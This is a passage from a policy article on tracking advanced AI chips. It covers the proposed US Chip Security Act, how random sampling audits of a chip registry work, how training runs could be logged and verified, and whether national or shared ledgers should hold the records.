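That reply goes somewhat too far. The June text says that nothing in it may be construed to direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything that meaningfully undermines the product's cybersecurity. This does not forbid such features, but the text does not support the claim that the bill demands a kill switch.

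Being able to make a chip answer a signed challenge also gives much less control over it than being able to switch it off. Recent Nvidia chips already answer such challenges for customers who want proof that their hardware is genuine. The greater danger may be the record, since spies and thieves would want a list of where every advanced chip is and who uses it. Giving local officials only the entries for their own area could lower that risk.

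A registry would also add to the paperwork for honest buyers. Rudometkin said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried about "vilifying an entire region", though his complaint was mainly about the new US licensing rules. Faster approvals for buyers whose chips always responded to checks would give them something in return. Similarly, the June text calls for the department to consider more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

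Foreign competition could also weaken the system. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Beijing has criticised the plan to put the chip bills in the defence act, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). China may also sell its own chips to buyers who dislike being tracked, and an American registry would not include those chips.

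### What an inspection of 300 chips can find

A registry lists where chips should be, and inspectors can test it without visiting every chip. Suppose it contains a million chips and 1% of them, or 10,000, are missing from their declared locations. An inspector checks 300 chips chosen at random from the registry. The chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspection finds at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The size of the registry hardly matters, and 300 checks would work almost as well for ten million chips with the same share missing.

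| Share of registered chips missing | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

If 0.1% of the chips in a registry of a million are missing, that is 1,000 chips, worth about $35 million at the price in the EarthMade case. A smuggler who takes a few chips from each of many sites could easily go undetected in a sample of 300.

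The arithmetic assumes that the inspector chooses individual chips at random from the whole registry. This is expensive because the 300 chips may be spread across 200 data centres. An inspector with a small travel budget might instead visit three sites and check 100 chips at each. If all the missing chips came from 1% of the sites, and the sites were the same size, the inspector would still check 300 chips but would have only about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99^3) of picking at least one site with missing chips.

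The inspector must also have each chip sign a cryptographic challenge, because reading its sticker won't reveal whether the chip is missing. The owner must have no time to hide that chips are missing. The Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The Super Micro case supports this argument, because the smugglers allegedly moved the stickers the day before a planned government visit.

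A chip missing from its recorded location hasn't necessarily been smuggled. A technician may have sent it for repair, or a clerk may have entered the wrong building. If honest mistakes affect 1% of entries, nearly every sample of 300 will produce at least one false alarm. The registry therefore needs accurate records of repairs, moves and scrapped chips, or inspectors will spend their time investigating clerical errors.

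Inspectors who draw their sample from a registry can't check chips that were never entered in it. If a seller registers 1,000,000 chips and leaves out 50,000, an inspector could find every listed chip in its place and still know nothing about the others. The best protection is to compare the registry with the factory's production records, which should show that 1,050,000 chips were made. The seller or the factory would then have to account for the difference. This check depends on the factory's honesty, but a regulator can audit a few factories much more easily than thousands of buyers.

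### Records of training runs

Some governments want to know when a company trains a very powerful AI model, but even a complete chip registry would not show what the chips compute. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and a large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

The simplest record of computing use is a declaration by the developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer counts the operations itself, so the notice's reliability depends on the developer.

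Much of the later work on stronger records starts from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs, and for rival countries to check each other's compliance with a future agreement. The proposal has three parts. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass a large stock of untracked chips.

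A chip can log a hash of the model's weights instead of a full snapshot. An inspector takes a chip, finds a hash in its log and asks the developer which training run produced it. The developer provides the saved weights, which must match the hash, along with the data and code for that stage of training. The inspector then repeats a short stretch of the training to check whether it produces the same weights. To protect trade secrets, the inspector could do this on a computer that both sides trust.

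This would be much better evidence than a signature on a form, because it is hard to invent a training history that ends at weights a chip has already recorded. The repeat won't match perfectly, because chips round numbers and small changes in the order of calculations lead to slightly different weights. The inspector has to allow for these differences, as GIA has to allow for differences within a diamond, and a cheat can try to keep false results within that allowance.

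Sampling works well here because large runs use so many chips. If an undeclared run occupied a tenth of a company's chips, checking the logs of 30 chips chosen at random would find at least one used in the run about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). A run on ten chips out of 10,000 would usually go undetected, but it would be far too small to train a leading model.

An accurate log of computing use can still be incomplete. It covers only chips that record their use, so a developer could train on unregistered chips or rent chips in a country outside the scheme. The developer could also split a training run between two companies, each of which truthfully declares an amount of computing below the legal threshold. Someone would have to combine the two companies' logs to see that the second had continued the first one's work.

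The description of the work may also be misleading. A company with 10,000 registered chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

| Use of the chips over 90 days | Declared operations | True operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 0.9 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Answering customers' questions | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
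| Total | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

The company has declared less than half of its training, keeping the declared amount below 10^25 operations, but its reported total still matches the number and speed of its chips. The coffee farm used the same trick with tonnes. Weight snapshots could expose the undeclared training, because a model's weights change during training and stay fixed while it answers questions. Customers' bills and the data traffic between chips would also help. None of this evidence would show what the model was for. A log might correctly record training on "biology texts" without showing whether the developer wanted to design medicines or weapons.

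Proposals from 2025 would give the hardware a larger role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses FlexHEG, a design that adds a secure processor to enforce rules on an AI chip. If it were strong enough, governments would no longer need to know where the chip was, because they could control its use from a distance. But that is close to the remote control Nvidia objects to. The Chip Security Act would not bring about such a design either, since the June text doesn't direct the department to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware.

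In the short run, officials will probably rely on records of who rents chips. Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. A cloud company can record a customer's name, payments and hours of use without new hardware. But a Chinese developer can rent through a shell company in Singapore, just as a smuggler can buy through one, so the customer's name, like an end-user statement, may not identify the real user.

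### Chips compared with diamonds, medicines and ore

| | AI chips | Diamonds | Medicines | 3T ore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | A few designers and fewer advanced factories | Several large miners and many small diggers | More than 1,300 in the US market | About 3,000 mines in ITSCI alone |
| Physical binding | A secret key inside the chip | Scans of the stone | A number on the package | A tag on the sack |
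| Resale | Resold or rented for several years | Resold for generations | A few sales, then a patient uses it | Mixed, then smelted |
| Power to inspect | Strong at home, by permission abroad | Only when an owner submits the stone | Strong over licensed firms | Weak where armed groups control the mines |

The best reason to expect a chip registry to work better than ITSCI is that few companies make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a registry could begin with production lists from a few factories. Inspectors at Rubaya, by contrast, never had a reliable count of the ore mined there.

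Chips are also better suited to tracking than ore, because they can't be melted together and each one can still be identified after several sales. In some ways they are better suited than diamonds, because a chip's built-in cryptographic key can confirm its identity without a laboratory test. Since the key is part of the chip itself, substituting another chip is much harder than swapping the pills in a numbered bottle.

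Inspecting chips abroad is less promising. American officials need the host government's consent to enter a data centre in Malaysia, and they will not get it in China. Unlike most buyers of diamonds or ore, however, the United States can refuse to supply the next generation of chips to a company that won't let inspectors in. This threat is serious because chips become outdated quickly, though it may not deter a shell company that wants only one large order.

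### Who should keep the record

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can keep export-control records in an ordinary database, because it writes the rules, issues the licences and can require companies to report. Companies might reasonably fear that an official would lose or alter an entry and blame them. BIS could give them a signed receipt for each report, which would protect them without the cost of a shared ledger.

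The case for a shared record would be stronger if the United States and China agreed to limit advanced AI. Neither would accept the other's private database as proof, because its rival could quietly change last year's chip count or invent a training log after an accusation. They might not trust any third party to run the record either.

Much of this can be done without a blockchain. If each government signs its declarations and gives the other a copy, neither can later deny or change what it declared. A government could keep its training logs secret by handing over a hash of the log each night and revealing the log itself only if an inspector asked for it. It should add a random number to each log before hashing it, because a rival could otherwise guess likely entries and test whether their hashes matched.

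A shared ledger is more useful when many countries take part or when chips move between their national lists. Suppose Japan sells 5,000 used chips to India. The chips should leave Japan's list and enter India's exactly once, and every member should see the same transfer. If members exchanged files instead, a dishonest government could send different versions to the United States and China. A ledger with a copy in each capital would expose the discrepancy immediately.

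The rules for a shared record would be difficult to negotiate. If a simple majority of members could accept entries, a large enough alliance could outvote its rivals and leave out their complaints. If the United States and China both had to approve every entry, either could block new entries during a dispute. An existing international body might find it easier to collect signed declarations and publish their hashes, as long as every member kept its own copies.

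Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can monitor each other's weapons using records simpler than a blockchain. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their long-range missiles and bombers every six months, gave each one a unique identifier, and allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. Each side still had the other's old lists but could no longer send inspectors to count the missiles.
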